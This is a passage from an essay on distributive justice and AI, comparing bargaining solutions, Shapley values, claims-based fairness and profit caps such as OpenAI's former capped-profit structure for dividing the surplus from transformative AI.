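Nash's condition about disappearing options is open to dispute. If a law forbids the developer to keep more than 451 units, and both sides measure their gains in income, the Nash solution still gives the developer 451, since the law removes only deals the parties would have turned down. But the developer would then get the most it could hope for, while everyone else would get half of the most they could hope for.

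*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) showed that a different set of four conditions also leads to a single solution. It kept efficiency, symmetry and the condition that units are arbitrary, but replaced the disputed condition with a requirement that a party never end up worse off when the range of deals expands in its favor. Under this solution, each party gives up the same proportion of the largest gain it could have expected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains. Under the law in the example, the developer could gain at most 450 units and everyone else at most 900. Each side would get two thirds of its maximum gain, which leaves the developer with 301 units and everyone else with 699.

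Without the law, each side could hope for the whole 900, so each gets half and the developer again has 451. With logarithms, the developer could gain at most ln 901, or 6.80, and everyone else at most ln(999/99), or 2.31. If the developer has 307 units, it gains 5.73 and everyone else gains 1.95. Each gain is 84 percent of that side's own maximum, so 307 is the solution.

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) gave much the same rule a moral purpose. His bargainers each claim as much as they could get from the deal and then make concessions. Under his principle of minimax relative concession, they choose the arrangement in which the largest concession, as a fraction of the claim, is smallest. With two parties, this matches the solution of Kalai and Smorodinsky. In the running example, each side gives up half its claim if the measure is income and 16 percent if it is the logarithm of income.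 Gauthier argued that the principle is impartial, and so rational bargaining and justice coincide.

| Rule and measure | Developer's income | Share | Share, larger case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, income | 451 | 45.1% | 49.5% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, logarithm of income | 307 | 30.7% | 38.1% |
| Nash, logarithm of income | 264 | 26.4% | 34.0% |

Every share in the table rises toward 50 percent as the economy grows. The logarithmic shares rise slowly, and the Nash share would be about 40 percent after a ten-thousandfold expansion. Unlike a fixed payment, these rules prevent the developer from ever owning nearly everything, at least when there are only two parties.

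### Counting the parties

The 50 percent comes from treating eight billion people as one party. Nash's paper covers two people, but the rule extends to more by multiplying everyone's gains together. If gains are measured in income, the surplus then splits equally among the parties. If every person on Earth bargained separately, the developer would get one eight-billionth of the surplus, about $91,000 a year on top of its original income, and so would everyone else.

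If 200 governments bargained for their countries, the developer would get one part in 201, or about 4.5 units, and San Marino would gain as much as India. If instead a hundred shareholders of the developer bargained separately with a single world negotiator, they would together get 892 units. Nash's conditions do not specify who counts as a party, so whoever draws up the list of parties largely decides the division.

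### Paying for contribution

The developer could argue that it deserves to keep what it adds to the world, but the same rule cannot be applied to everyone else as well. The developer adds 901 units to a world that had 99, and everyone else adds 999 to a developer that had 1, so paying both in full would take 1,900 units when there are only 1,000. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham make the same point in *The Shapley Value* with a group whose members are all essential. If any member left, the group would produce nothing, so each one adds the full value and they cannot all be paid what they add.

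In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed crediting each party with the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. This average is the party's Shapley value. The developer adds 1 unit if it joins first and 901 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 451, the same as its share under the two bargaining solutions. Everyone else's is 549. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the value an *a priori* evaluation of a player's prospects, meaning an estimate of what a position is worth before anyone has played.

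Only this average meets three conditions, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*. First, the parties who contribute divide exactly what they produce, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing. Second, two parties who could swap places without changing anything get the same payment. Third, if the parties cooperate on two projects, each party's payment for both together equals the sum of its payments for each.

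Rivals reduce what a developer gets. Suppose that *k* firms could each build the same AI, and that only one is needed. Everyone else adds the whole surplus if at least one developer has arrived before them. This happens in *k*/(*k* + 1) of the possible orders, so everyone else gets that share of the surplus. The table assumes that the developers jointly started with 1 unit and that everyone else is a single party.

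| Number of developers | Everyone else's part of the surplus | Developers' combined share of world income | The same under Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 30.1% | 60.1% |
| 4 | 4/5 | 18.1% | 72.1% |
| 9 | 9/10 | 9.1% | 81.1% |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. The Nash product assumes that the deal needs every party's consent, so each additional developer gets another equal share. The Shapley value accounts for everyone else's option to deal with a different developer, so it reflects competition better, though it may still be too generous to developers. In game theory, a division is in the core if no group could do better by leaving and cooperating on its own. With two developers, everyone else could produce the whole surplus with either one, so neither developer gets any of it in the core. With only one developer, the core is the same wide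 range of divisions that the Pareto criterion allows.

The developer's share rises when people are replaceable. Suppose that individuals join separately, and that the surplus grows in proportion to how many have joined until it reaches 900. If the AI needs everybody's participation, the developer on average joins after half the people, so it still gets half the surplus. If any half of them would be enough, the developer's average contribution rises to 675 units and its share of world income to 67.6 percent. If any tenth would be enough, its share is 85.6 percent. People whom the AI does not need, either as workers or as customers, get none of the surplus. AI that does every job could put most of humanity in that position, so paying by contribution would give people little protection when they most needed it.

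### What each side brings to the table

The 451 units depend on the developer getting nothing extra if talks fail. Nash limited his theory to situations in which neither person can affect the other without consent, but an AI developer can usually sell its product without the rest of the world's consent. If it could collect 700 units that way while everyone else stayed at 99, only 201 units would be left to bargain over, and the developer would end up with about 800.

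The developer can also gain by making threats. If it could credibly threaten to cut everyone else's income by 40 units if they refused to deal, splitting the gains from that lower starting point would give it 471 units instead of 451, an extra half unit for each unit of threatened harm. Rawls rejected bargaining solutions in 1958 for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996) quotes his objection that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly a principle of fairness".

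Even a refusal to work hard can benefit the developer. In the example with ε at 0.25, where the surplus shrinks as the developer keeps less of it, the developer got 121 units under the difference principle. Under the Nash rule with income as the measure, the product of the gains is largest when the developer keeps 60 percent of the surplus. The developer then gets 476 units, and everyone else gets 416 instead of the 580 they could have had.

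Gauthier answered the objection by restricting what counts as a starting position. He rejected James Buchanan's proposal to begin from whatever would happen without cooperation, and John Harsanyi's proposal to begin from the outcome of the parties' threats. His proviso, which forbids bettering oneself by making others worse off, applies before the bargaining begins. So the developer could not bargain from its threat to cut other people's income by 40 units, though it could still refuse to sell and its customers could still refuse to buy.

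This is a good answer to threats, but wealth and talent that a party gained without harming anybody still count, and on the logarithmic scale a richer developer gets a better deal. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, calls Gauthier's theory partial because it divides only the gains from cooperation and leaves what people had before unchanged. The subtitle of *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) asks whether the "fixed social inequalities" are acceptable.

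Gauthier also thought that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, because it depends on ideology, history or unequal technology. A developer that expects its technological lead to last would have little reason to worry about this instability. By 2013, according to Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Rational Choice Theory*, Gauthier no longer believed that orthodox rational choice could justify his principle, although he still defended it as a principle of justice.

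The assumption of equal bargaining skill is also fragile. The economist Thomas Schelling criticized the symmetry condition in 1959, and without it the remaining conditions allow more than one division. A rule that gave the developer's gain nine times the weight of everyone else's would meet Nash's other conditions and leave the developer with 811 units. A company whose AI negotiates for it might well bargain nine times as effectively.

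Some critics object to measuring the gains in utility. If two people compete for a prize worth one dollar to one of them and ten dollars to the other, both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions recommend a fair coin toss, just as they would if it were worth a dollar to either. The units on each person's utility scale are arbitrary, so neither solution can take into account that one side needs the money more.

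### What everyone can claim

Arguments about entitlement start from what people may claim, regardless of their bargaining power. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from technologies that transform life and create enormous value, as advanced AI may. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies such a claim would bind.

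The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt royalty-free after one of its engineers invented it in 1959. By current estimates, the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

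Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights sets only a floor on what people receive. People have rights to food, health, education and shelter, and if they need a technology to secure these, they have a claim to it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this kind of claim "capped" because it ends once people's needs are met. The cap applies to what people can demand, so it does not limit what a developer may keep. A floor of $40,000 a year for each of eight billion people would take about 395 units, so the developer could keep up to 60.5 percent of world income in the running example and 96 percent in the larger case. The floor might rise with the technology, since what a right to health includes depends partly on what medicine can do.

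The other arguments do not depend on unmet needs. The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good for others, applies to any benefit that a technology can create. In its demanding form, everyone must always do whatever has the best overall results. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh prefer a milder version, under which people should do something extraordinarily good if the cost to them is minor. This claim still applies after everyone's needs are met, but the permitted cost limits how much it can require. If a minor cost is 1 percent of the developer's 901 units, everyone else gets about 9. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the cost should be judged in relation to the good it does, which could justify asking for far more. They acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters.

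An argument from luck comes closest to limiting concentration. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country, through no fault of their own. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that people with good fortune have a responsibility to make life chances fairer, and that technology is a powerful way to do it. This claim lasts as long as unchosen inequality does and grows stronger with it, so a developer with 90 percent of world income would face a stronger claim than one with 30 percent. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that people may be entitled to benefits they create through their own effort and skill, which would protect part of what a developer earns.

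The "tree of knowledge" argument is about repayment. AI companies build on mathematics and science that people accumulated over centuries, and on present-day work by teachers, miners, taxpayers and many others. Nozick denied that people must pay for public goods that simply come their way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. They concede that fishers, young children and remote islanders may not have contributed to AI, but because nobody can trace each contribution, they consider it best in practice to let everyone benefit. The difficulty of tracing contributions is a fair reason to include everybody, but it also means that nobody can calculate what fraction of the 900 units the contributors earned, as the Shapley value would require.

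The argument from global institutions is that trade rules, property law and sanctions shape the lives of people who never agreed to them, so the world economy may have to meet standards of justice like those within a country. Some philosophers would apply the same principles as at home, such as Rawls's difference principle, which would limit the developer's share. Others ask only that everybody have enough, which sets just a floor. On this weaker view, much of the claim would disappear once the institutions were just.

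Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject only an exclusive right to the benefits, and do not say how much a developer may keep. They think the amount depends on unmet rights, the size of the possible benefit, who contributed, how just the background conditions are, and whether governments and others are doing their part, but they do not say how much weight each factor carries. They conclude that in almost all cases like today's everyone has a claim to something significant, and that some people may be entitled to more than others.

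The five arguments also don't specify the means, which could include free access, redistribution of profits or ordinary sales at prices that do not unduly limit use. If AI doubled everyone else's combined income to 198 units but left the developer with 80 percent of world income, the others would surely have benefited significantly. Someone who accepts all five arguments could regard that outcome as just, or could use the argument from luck to condemn it.

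### Claims in proportion to their strength

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* quotes the philosopher John Broome's view that equal claims require equal satisfaction, stronger claims require more than weaker ones, and weaker claims still require some. *How to be absolutely fair part I* summarizes the theory as "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". For Broome, a claim is a duty owed to a particular person, so a general reason to make the world better is not a claim.

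A claim has an amount as well as a strength, and *To be fair* uses this distinction to criticize a version of the theory that leaves out strength. A worker may have a very strong claim to $30,000, and an investor a weaker claim to $1 billion. To produce a figure for AI, the formula would need a list of everyone with a claim, the amount each may claim, and a scale for comparing the strength of different claims, such as an investor's claim to a promised return and a teacher's claim to repayment.

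Suppose, for illustration, that the developer has a claim to 600 units of the surplus for its work and investment, and that everyone else has a claim to all 900 as heirs to the common stock of knowledge. The claims add up to 1,500, which is more than the surplus. If they are equally strong, each side gets 60 percent of its claim, which is 360 for the developer and 540 for everyone else. If everyone else's claim is twice as strong, the developer gets 37.5 percent of its claim and everyone else gets 75 percent, or 225 and 675. If the developer's claim is twice as strong, it gets 514 and everyone else gets 386. Including its original unit, the developer ends up with 36, 23 or 52 percent of world income in the three cases, respectively.

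The formula therefore determines the division once the amounts and strengths of the claims are specified, and it never gives either side the whole surplus if both have some claim. But it is hard to see how anyone could measure the strengths. People who agree that a displaced worker has a stronger claim than a shareholder may have no idea whether it is twice or twenty times as strong.

Fairness may not be the only consideration, either. *Treating Broome Fairly* discusses a doctor who cannot satisfy every patient's claim, in a case where the only fair option is to treat nobody. The doctor should obviously still treat somebody. By the same reasoning, a government might give a developer more than its claims deserve if the AI would otherwise never exist and everyone else would be poorer.

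The result in a larger economy depends on whether the claims grow too. If each side's claim is a fixed fraction of the surplus, a developer whose claim is as strong as the other side's gets 39.6 percent of world income, close to its share in the smaller case. If the claims stay at 600 and 900 units, the larger surplus of 9,900 covers them in full and leaves 8,400 units that nobody has a claim to. A developer that kept the remainder would have 90 percent of world income without leaving any claim unsatisfied.

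## Caps on what developers may keep

A developer's share depends on who counts as a party under the bargaining rules, and on how strong each claim is under Broome's theory. A cap can be set without settling either, because it limits what a developer may keep and leaves open who gets the rest. As the economy grows, the choice of what to measure the cap in matters more than the number. The table shows the largest share of world income that a developer could keep under several caps in the running example, where one unit is about $810 billion.

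| Cap | World income of 1,000 | World income of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion a year for each firm | 0.12% | 0.012% |
| 100 times an investment of 1 unit, paid out over 20 years | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 percent of gross world product for each firm | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 times other people's average income, with 10,000 owners | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 1,000 times other people's average income, with 10 million owners | 56% | 56% |

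### A fixed sum

Under Bostrom's ceiling, a firm's shareholders could keep up to about a trillion dollars a year (1.23 units), and the rest would be divided equally among everyone on Earth. A developer with 901 units would hand over nearly 900, or about $91,000 a year per person. In the larger case, each person would get about $1 million a year, and the developer would keep about one part in 8,000 of world income.

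A fixed floor lets the developer's share climb toward 100 percent as the economy grows, but a fixed ceiling pushes it toward zero.

Firms hardly ever reach Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling, but that sum would become less exceptional as the economy grew. In an economy a hundred times larger, a trillion dollars would be like $10 billion today, which dozens of ordinary companies earn. Inflation of 3 percent a year would also cut the ceiling's value to about $230 billion in fifty years unless the contract adjusted for it. A limit that moves with the world economy, like the schedule of O'Keefe and colleagues, avoids both problems.

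Bostrom's ceiling also applies to each firm separately, so if 730 firms divided the 901 units evenly, none would reach it and together they would keep everything.

### A multiple of the investment

One AI company, OpenAI, did adopt a cap. It began as a nonprofit but came to believe that it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Employees' returns were also capped, and anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. Co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit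 Era*.

A hundredfold return is a loose limit for an investor, but it could be a tight limit on a share of world income. In *Profit or Purpose*, an episode of the podcast *Capitalisn't* about the company, the hosts calculate that a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. One of them, the Chicago finance professor Luigi Zingales, regards this as almost no limit at all. But if investors put 1 unit into the developer in the running example and could take its profits as they came in, they would reach 100 units in about six weeks, or in under four days in the larger case, and would get nothing after that.

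The cap limits investors' returns to a multiple of what they invest, but it does not limit how much they invest. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples, and it negotiated each investor's cap separately. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post about how widely people had misunderstood this, reports that chief executive Sam Altman put the cap at "single digits" in 2021. But the sums invested were growing, and by 2025 OpenAI thought it might eventually need trillions of dollars. On an investment of $1 trillion, a cap of 100 times would allow investors $100 trillion, more than the world produced in 2017, and even a cap of seven times would allow $7 trillion. If an economy ten times larger needs ten times the capital, the investors' limit is also ten times larger, so the share of the economy they may receive does not fall.

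Regulators who let electricity companies earn a fixed return on their capital have long worried that this encourages the companies to buy more equipment than they need. A cap set as a multiple of the money invested gives an AI developer a similar reason to raise money it doesn't need.

A cap can also rise over time. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2023, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from that period set a target of $92 billion, about seven times the investment. GeekWire, covering the trial where the figures came out, reported that a footnote provided for an increase of 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate the return would roughly double in four years and, if the increases continued, reach about ten times its original level after 13 years and a hundred times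 after 25. The cap would shrink as a share of the world economy only if AI made the economy grow by more than 20 percent a year.

This kind of cap limits how much investors and employees can receive, but it does not limit how much the organization can keep. Money above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the company. If the nonprofit counts as an owner, the developer as a whole could have kept 90 percent of world income without breaking the rule. Unlike a shareholder, the nonprofit had a legal duty to use the money for humanity's benefit, but the caps did not require it to pay out a particular sum by a particular date.

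### Why OpenAI removed its cap

In 2020, Altman said that AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, might let OpenAI "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". He added that this was certainly not for one group of investors to have. In 2023, he told Congress that binding legal commitments capped the profits of investors and employees. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes both remarks to argue against OpenAI's plans to restructure.

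Altman then announced in a letter that OpenAI would replace the caps with ordinary stock (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. The change took effect on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same kind of stock and gain in proportion as the company grows. The nonprofit, which became the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to returns above the caps and received a stake in the company instead.

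Obsolete questions Altman's reason. The caps would have cost investors money only if OpenAI did extremely well, so if competition had made that unlikely, there was little reason to fight to remove them. This argument is good for the first investors, who had a hundredfold cap, but weaker for later investors, whose caps were much lower. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. That was already well above its $92 billion target, even though OpenAI was still far from dominating the world economy.

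The low multiples may also explain why people disagreed about whether the caps made it harder to raise money. Zingales argued that a limit of 100 times did not really constrain OpenAI. But *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that investors in recent rounds had made their money conditional on removing the cap. An investor limited to a few times her money, in a business that might fail completely, had much more reason to object than one limited to a hundred times.

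Removing the caps matters most if AI produces a windfall. Obsolete uses an economist's estimates of the value of AGI to imagine an OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that. With its 27 percent of the stock, it would have $8.3 trillion, about 90 times its old target. The caps would have kept reducing investors' share of the company's value as that value grew, but with stock their share stays the same.

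A cap in a contract lasts only as long as the people who can change the contract want to keep it. OpenAI's cap lasted six years, during which there was no windfall. The nonprofit stood to receive any returns above the cap, but its own board approved removing the cap. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the removal but agreed not to, on conditions that mostly concerned safety and control. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued. In May 2026, a jury found OpenAI not liable and concluded that his claims came too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to Dechert (2026), the law firm that represented Microsoft.

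### A share of the world economy

A cap of 10 percent of gross world product would let one developer keep 100 units in the running example and 1,000 in the larger case. Because it grows with the economy, it never becomes trivially small or uselessly large, as a fixed sum can. The windfall function is looser, leaving a single firm with at most 53.2 percent of gross world product. Bostrom's proposed pact among states is looser still, since a state would share only its output beyond 90 percent of the world's. Under the same rule, a developer would give up 1 of its 901 units in the running example and 901 of its 9,901 in the larger case.

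A cap of ten percent of gross world product would still let one company keep an enormous amount. In 2017, that would have been about $8 trillion, roughly twice what the US federal government spent that year.

If each firm could keep up to 10 percent of the world's income, ten firms could together take all of it. A government could instead cap the whole AI industry at 10 percent, but it would then have to divide that allowance among firms. Dividing it according to past profits would protect the companies that already led the field. Auctioning it would let new firms compete for a share and give the proceeds to the public.

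When the cap is a share of world income, a developer at the limit still has some reason to increase world income but gains nothing by taking business from rivals. If the cap is a tenth and the developer adds 10 units to world income, the limit rises by 1 unit, so it keeps a tenth of what it added. If it earns 10 more units by taking business from a rival, world income stays the same and it keeps none of them. Under a fixed ceiling, it would keep nothing in either case.

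### A multiple of other people's income

A cap can also compare people directly. Suppose that a developer's owners may receive, on average, 1,000 times what everybody else receives on average. With *n* owners in a world of eight billion people, their share of world income can be at most

1,000*n* / (1,000*n* + 8 billion − *n*).

| Owners | Their largest share of world income | Average owner's income, running example | Average income of everyone else |
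|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.12% | $101 million | $101,000 |
| 1 million | 11% | $90 million | $90,000 |
| 10 million | 56% | $45 million | $45,000 |
| 100 million | 93% | $7.5 million | $7,500 |

Growth does not change these shares, and the percentages are the same in the larger case even though every income in the table is ten times as high. But the shares depend heavily on the number of owners. A multiple that limits a developer with 10,000 owners very strictly would hardly limit one with 100 million. About eight million owners could together hold half of world income under the cap, which is not many for a company whose shares are held in pension funds and savings accounts.

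In the last row, everyone else would get less than the roughly $10,000 a year they had on average before AI. A developer could obey the cap and still fail the Pareto test, so the cap doesn't remove the need for a guaranteed minimum for everyone else.

A cap on the owners' average income also does little to limit what any one of them receives. If 10,000 people own the developer and give one share to each of 10 million customers, the cap would allow the enlarged group 56 percent of world income, and nearly all of it could go to the original 10,000. Each of them would then have about $45 billion a year, a million times what other people have. Applying the cap to each person would prevent this, although an owner could still divide her shares among her relatives.

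The choice between average and median matters too. If nine in ten people outside the firm earn $10,000 and the rest earn $910,000, the average is $100,000 but the median, or middle income, is $10,000. A cap of 1,000 times the average would let each owner receive up to $100 million, compared with $10 million if the cap used the median. A developer could raise an average-based cap by making a small number of outsiders very rich, whereas raising a median-based cap would require it to help people in the middle, although it could still ignore the poorest third. Tying the cap to the lowest incomes would give the developer a reason to help the poorest too, much as Rawls wanted institutions to benefit the worst off.

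### An upper line on wealth

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns gives the best-known moral case for an upper limit on what a person may own, a view she calls limitarianism. She has two main arguments. Very rich people can turn money into political influence, which undermines the equal standing of citizens in a democracy. Money beyond what people need to flourish also does little for them, while it could meet others' urgent needs. For a country like the Netherlands, with good public services and pensions, she has suggested that governments aim to keep anyone from having more than about 10 million euros, and that people treat about 1 million as their own moral limit.

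Her argument about urgent needs weakens as the economy grows. Guaranteeing everyone an income of $40,000 would take about 4 percent of world income in the larger case, and once governments had paid for that, few urgent needs would remain to justify taking more from the rich. Her argument about democracy does not weaken in this way, because influence depends largely on how much richer one person is than another. In a very rich world, the case for a cap would therefore rest mostly on concerns about power.

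The limit on wealth would also have to rise. If people shared the income in the larger case equally, each would have about $1 million a year, and someone who saved all of it would reach Robeyns's $10 million limit in ten years. That figure fits a particular country at a particular time. In a world transformed by AI, the limit would probably have to be a multiple of ordinary wealth.

A limit on what each person may own differs from a limit on firms because it would spread the income widely without making the company smaller. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at its restructuring. If nobody could own more than $10 million of it, it would need at least 50,000 owners, and a company worth $30.9 trillion would need about three million. The limit wouldn't necessarily spread control, because a founder could still run the company by holding $10 million of shares with special voting rights.

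### The reward for building more

The usual objection to a cap is that a firm has no reason to produce beyond it. A high rate can have the same effect even without a cap. Suppose a moderately risky project earns 20 percent a year before tax. A 25 percent corporate tax takes 5 points, and the windfall clause's top rate of 50 percent takes 10 more if the firm cannot deduct the donation from its taxes. The remaining 5 percent is probably less than investors could get elsewhere for the same risk, so the firm would not build the project.

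As O'Keefe and colleagues reply, a rate of 50 percent leaves some room to invest, but the projects a firm drops are still a loss. They also suggest that fame or love of the work motivates many top earners more than money does. That may be true of researchers and athletes, but it doesn't describe investors such as pension funds well. Defenders of the clause can more plausibly accept that it would discourage some innovation and argue that its benefits outweigh that loss.

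The cost might add up over time. In models by the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, the best tax on income from capital is zero in the long run, because a tax that slows investment also lowers future wages. A dollar grows to $117 after fifty years at 10 percent a year, but to only $11 at 5 percent. This argument is serious in an economy where new machines make workers more productive. It is less persuasive if AI comes to do nearly every job, because extra capital would then barely raise wages, and people without shares would benefit from growth mainly through lower prices and whatever the rules made owners pay.

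How much a cap discourages investment depends partly on how much more a developer can earn before reaching it. Under Bostrom's ceiling of $1 trillion a year, the developer in the running example, which already earns $810 billion, could gain at most $190 billion a year from raising world income tenfold. If investors require a 10 percent annual return, that gain would justify spending about $1.9 trillion. A new firm could earn the whole trillion every year, which would justify spending up to $10 trillion. The ceiling might therefore be high enough to get the first transformative system built, but still give its builder no reason to pay for the next one.

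Unlike a windfall clause, a hard cap also removes a monopolist's incentive to charge prices that would push its profit above the limit. The firm could cut prices until its profit fell back to the cap, passing the surplus directly to customers. Its owners would lose nothing, so the firm might need only a little public pressure to do this.

Exempting an ordinary return would help with new projects. If the clause ignored the first 10 percent of a project's return on capital and took half of the rest, the project with a 20 percent return would owe 5 points under the clause and 5 in tax, and investors would keep 10 instead of 5. The annual increase in Microsoft's figure would have worked similarly, because investors who waited longer for their money would have been entitled to more of it.

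### Getting close to 100 percent

In theory, a rate that keeps rising but never reaches 100 percent would satisfy the incentive alignment that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted. Suppose a firm's profit is *p* percent of gross world product and it may keep 10*p*/(10 + *p*) percent. The firm always keeps less than 10 percent of gross world product, but it keeps a little more with each dollar it earns.

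| Profit (% of GWP) | Kept (% of GWP) | Rate on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 17% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 75% |
| 50 | 8.3 | 97% |
| 90.1 | 9.0 | 99% |

This schedule gives a much lower limit than 53.2 percent without any sudden jump. But at the bottom of the table, a firm keeps one cent of the next dollar, and a project that earns 20 percent a year would return 0.2 percent to its investors. For anything that costs money to build, this is practically a hard cap. The one cent might still stop the firm from wasting money or hiding its profits, if doing so costs it anything.

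Investment depends on how high the rate is, not on whether it reaches 100 percent. If everyone else's income were the only concern, the best rate would be 1/(1 + ε), and a higher rate would leave them with less money. Letting developers keep less than this rate allows therefore needs a reason other than income, such as the danger of concentrated power.

### Gains that a cap would block

In the earlier example, the developer can raise its own income from 200 units to 9,500 by building a system that leaves everyone else at 500. A cap of 50 percent of world income would forbid this gain and so violate the Pareto criterion.

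Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, a name that comes from Derek Parfit. He asked whether, if half the population were blind, it would be better in any way to blind everyone else. Someone who values equality for its own sake seems to have to say yes, at least in one respect. A cap that destroys 9,300 units to keep the owners from getting too far ahead faces the same objection.

Most caps are less vulnerable than this example suggests, because they move income instead of destroying it. Bostrom's ceiling would send the 9,300 units to humanity. The developer would object, but everyone else would gain, so the uncapped outcome would not be Pareto superior to the capped one. The Pareto objection applies only if the developer responds by not building the system, and even then a government could offer to let it keep most of the gain if it gives up the rest.

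Another reply is that wealth may harm other people by giving the developer power over them, in which case blocking the gain is not levelling down. This seems the best defense of a cap on AI developers, and it matches Robeyns's argument about democracy. But it depends on whether the wealth does give the developer such power, and it gives no reason to cap an owner whose wealth is harmless.

The philosopher Larry Temkin rejects the objection's assumption that an outcome cannot be worse unless it is worse for someone. He points out that we may think it bad when wicked people do better than good ones, even if this harms no one. Egalitarians can also say that equality is only one value among several, so blinding people would be better in one way but much worse overall. That reply avoids the absurd conclusion, but it provides little support for a strict cap, because on this view a large enough gain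 for the owners would outweigh equality.

One way to try to combine equality with the Pareto principle is to approve every Pareto improvement, and to choose the more equal arrangement when neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. This works with two groups, the developer and everyone else. If everyone else is poorer than the developer in both arrangements, and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, the arrangement that gives them more gives the developer less, so it's also more equal. With three groups, the rule can produce a cycle, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

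| | Owners | Professionals | Laborers | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Q | 100 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| R | 100 | 50 | 25 | 75 |

P ranks above Q because it is more equal, and Q ranks above R for the same reason. But R ranks above P, because the owners gain and nobody loses. Leximin avoids this cycle by ranking Q first, then R, then P. Work on the general problem by the economist Bertil Tungodden and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne suggests that a rule which respects the Pareto principle and otherwise gives equality strong priority ends up close to maximin.

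Maximin sets no upper limit on a developer's share, so it could allow a developer 95 percent of world income. Any cap that sometimes binds will block some gains that would leave nobody worse off, so a government must either accept that or make exceptions. But if it lifts the cap whenever a developer would otherwise refuse to build, the developer has a reason to refuse, and the limit again depends on what the developer demands. A government worried about power should probably keep the cap and accept that it will occasionally block a harmless gain.

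### Ways around a cap

Splitting a firm gets around a ceiling on each firm, but not a cap set as a multiple of investment, because each investor's limit depends on how much she invested. She could still get around that cap by reinvesting. An investor who turned $10 million into $1 billion could put the billion into another company on the same terms and receive $100 billion, and a third round would bring $10 trillion. Each investment would stay within the limit of 100 times the amount invested. Only a cap on a person's total wealth or income would prevent this.

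Exempting new investors gives firms another way to escape a windfall clause. A firm that signs one may struggle to raise money, because investors prefer rivals that have not signed. It could therefore limit its promise to the profits that belong to its existing shares. If it has 80 shares and issues 10 more, the top rate on its total profits falls only from 50 percent to 44.4 percent. But a start-up that signs when it consists of three founders could sell new shares in one funding round after another, and pay its staff in new shares too, until the original ones make up 1 percent of the company. It could then sell a few more shares and use the money to buy back the originals, leaving no profits for the clause to cover.

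An investor can also earn money from a developer in ways other than returns on shares. Microsoft is both a shareholder in OpenAI and one of its main suppliers. Under the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft reportedly kept its right to roughly 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue for a time, according to Transformer. GeekWire later cited a report that a new deal had capped those payments at $38 billion. A limit on returns from shares would not apply to the revenue payments or the profit on cloud services. If the owners of a capped developer also owned its data centers, they could raise the rent until the developer had hardly any profit subject to the cap.

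A cap on each person's total income would catch the rent, the revenue payments and the dividends, whichever company paid them. No private contract could impose it, because a contract binds only the parties that sign. A government could impose it through its tax system, but owners could move to a country without the cap unless other governments adopted it too.

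## Public ownership stakes and share pledges

Owners can get around a cap by taking money out of the company in a way its drafters did not anticipate. Public ownership avoids part of this problem because a share of stock entitles the public to a fixed fraction of whatever the company pays its owners, and of the price if someone buys the company. Nobody has to define a windfall or choose brackets. But public ownership sets no limit on what private owners can receive from their own shares.

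### What a stake captures

Public ownership differs most clearly from a windfall clause when a company reinvests. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, a developer that earned 901 units and spent 600 of them on its next AI would owe about 119. If the public instead owned 20 percent of the developer, it would have a claim to 60 of the remaining 301 units and to a fifth of the new AI, worth another 120 if the AI is worth what it cost. Delaying the payout does not shrink the public's share, because the money stays in a company the public partly owns.

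Suppose that the public owns a fraction *s* of the developer, and that everyone else's other income stays at 99 units. The private owners then receive

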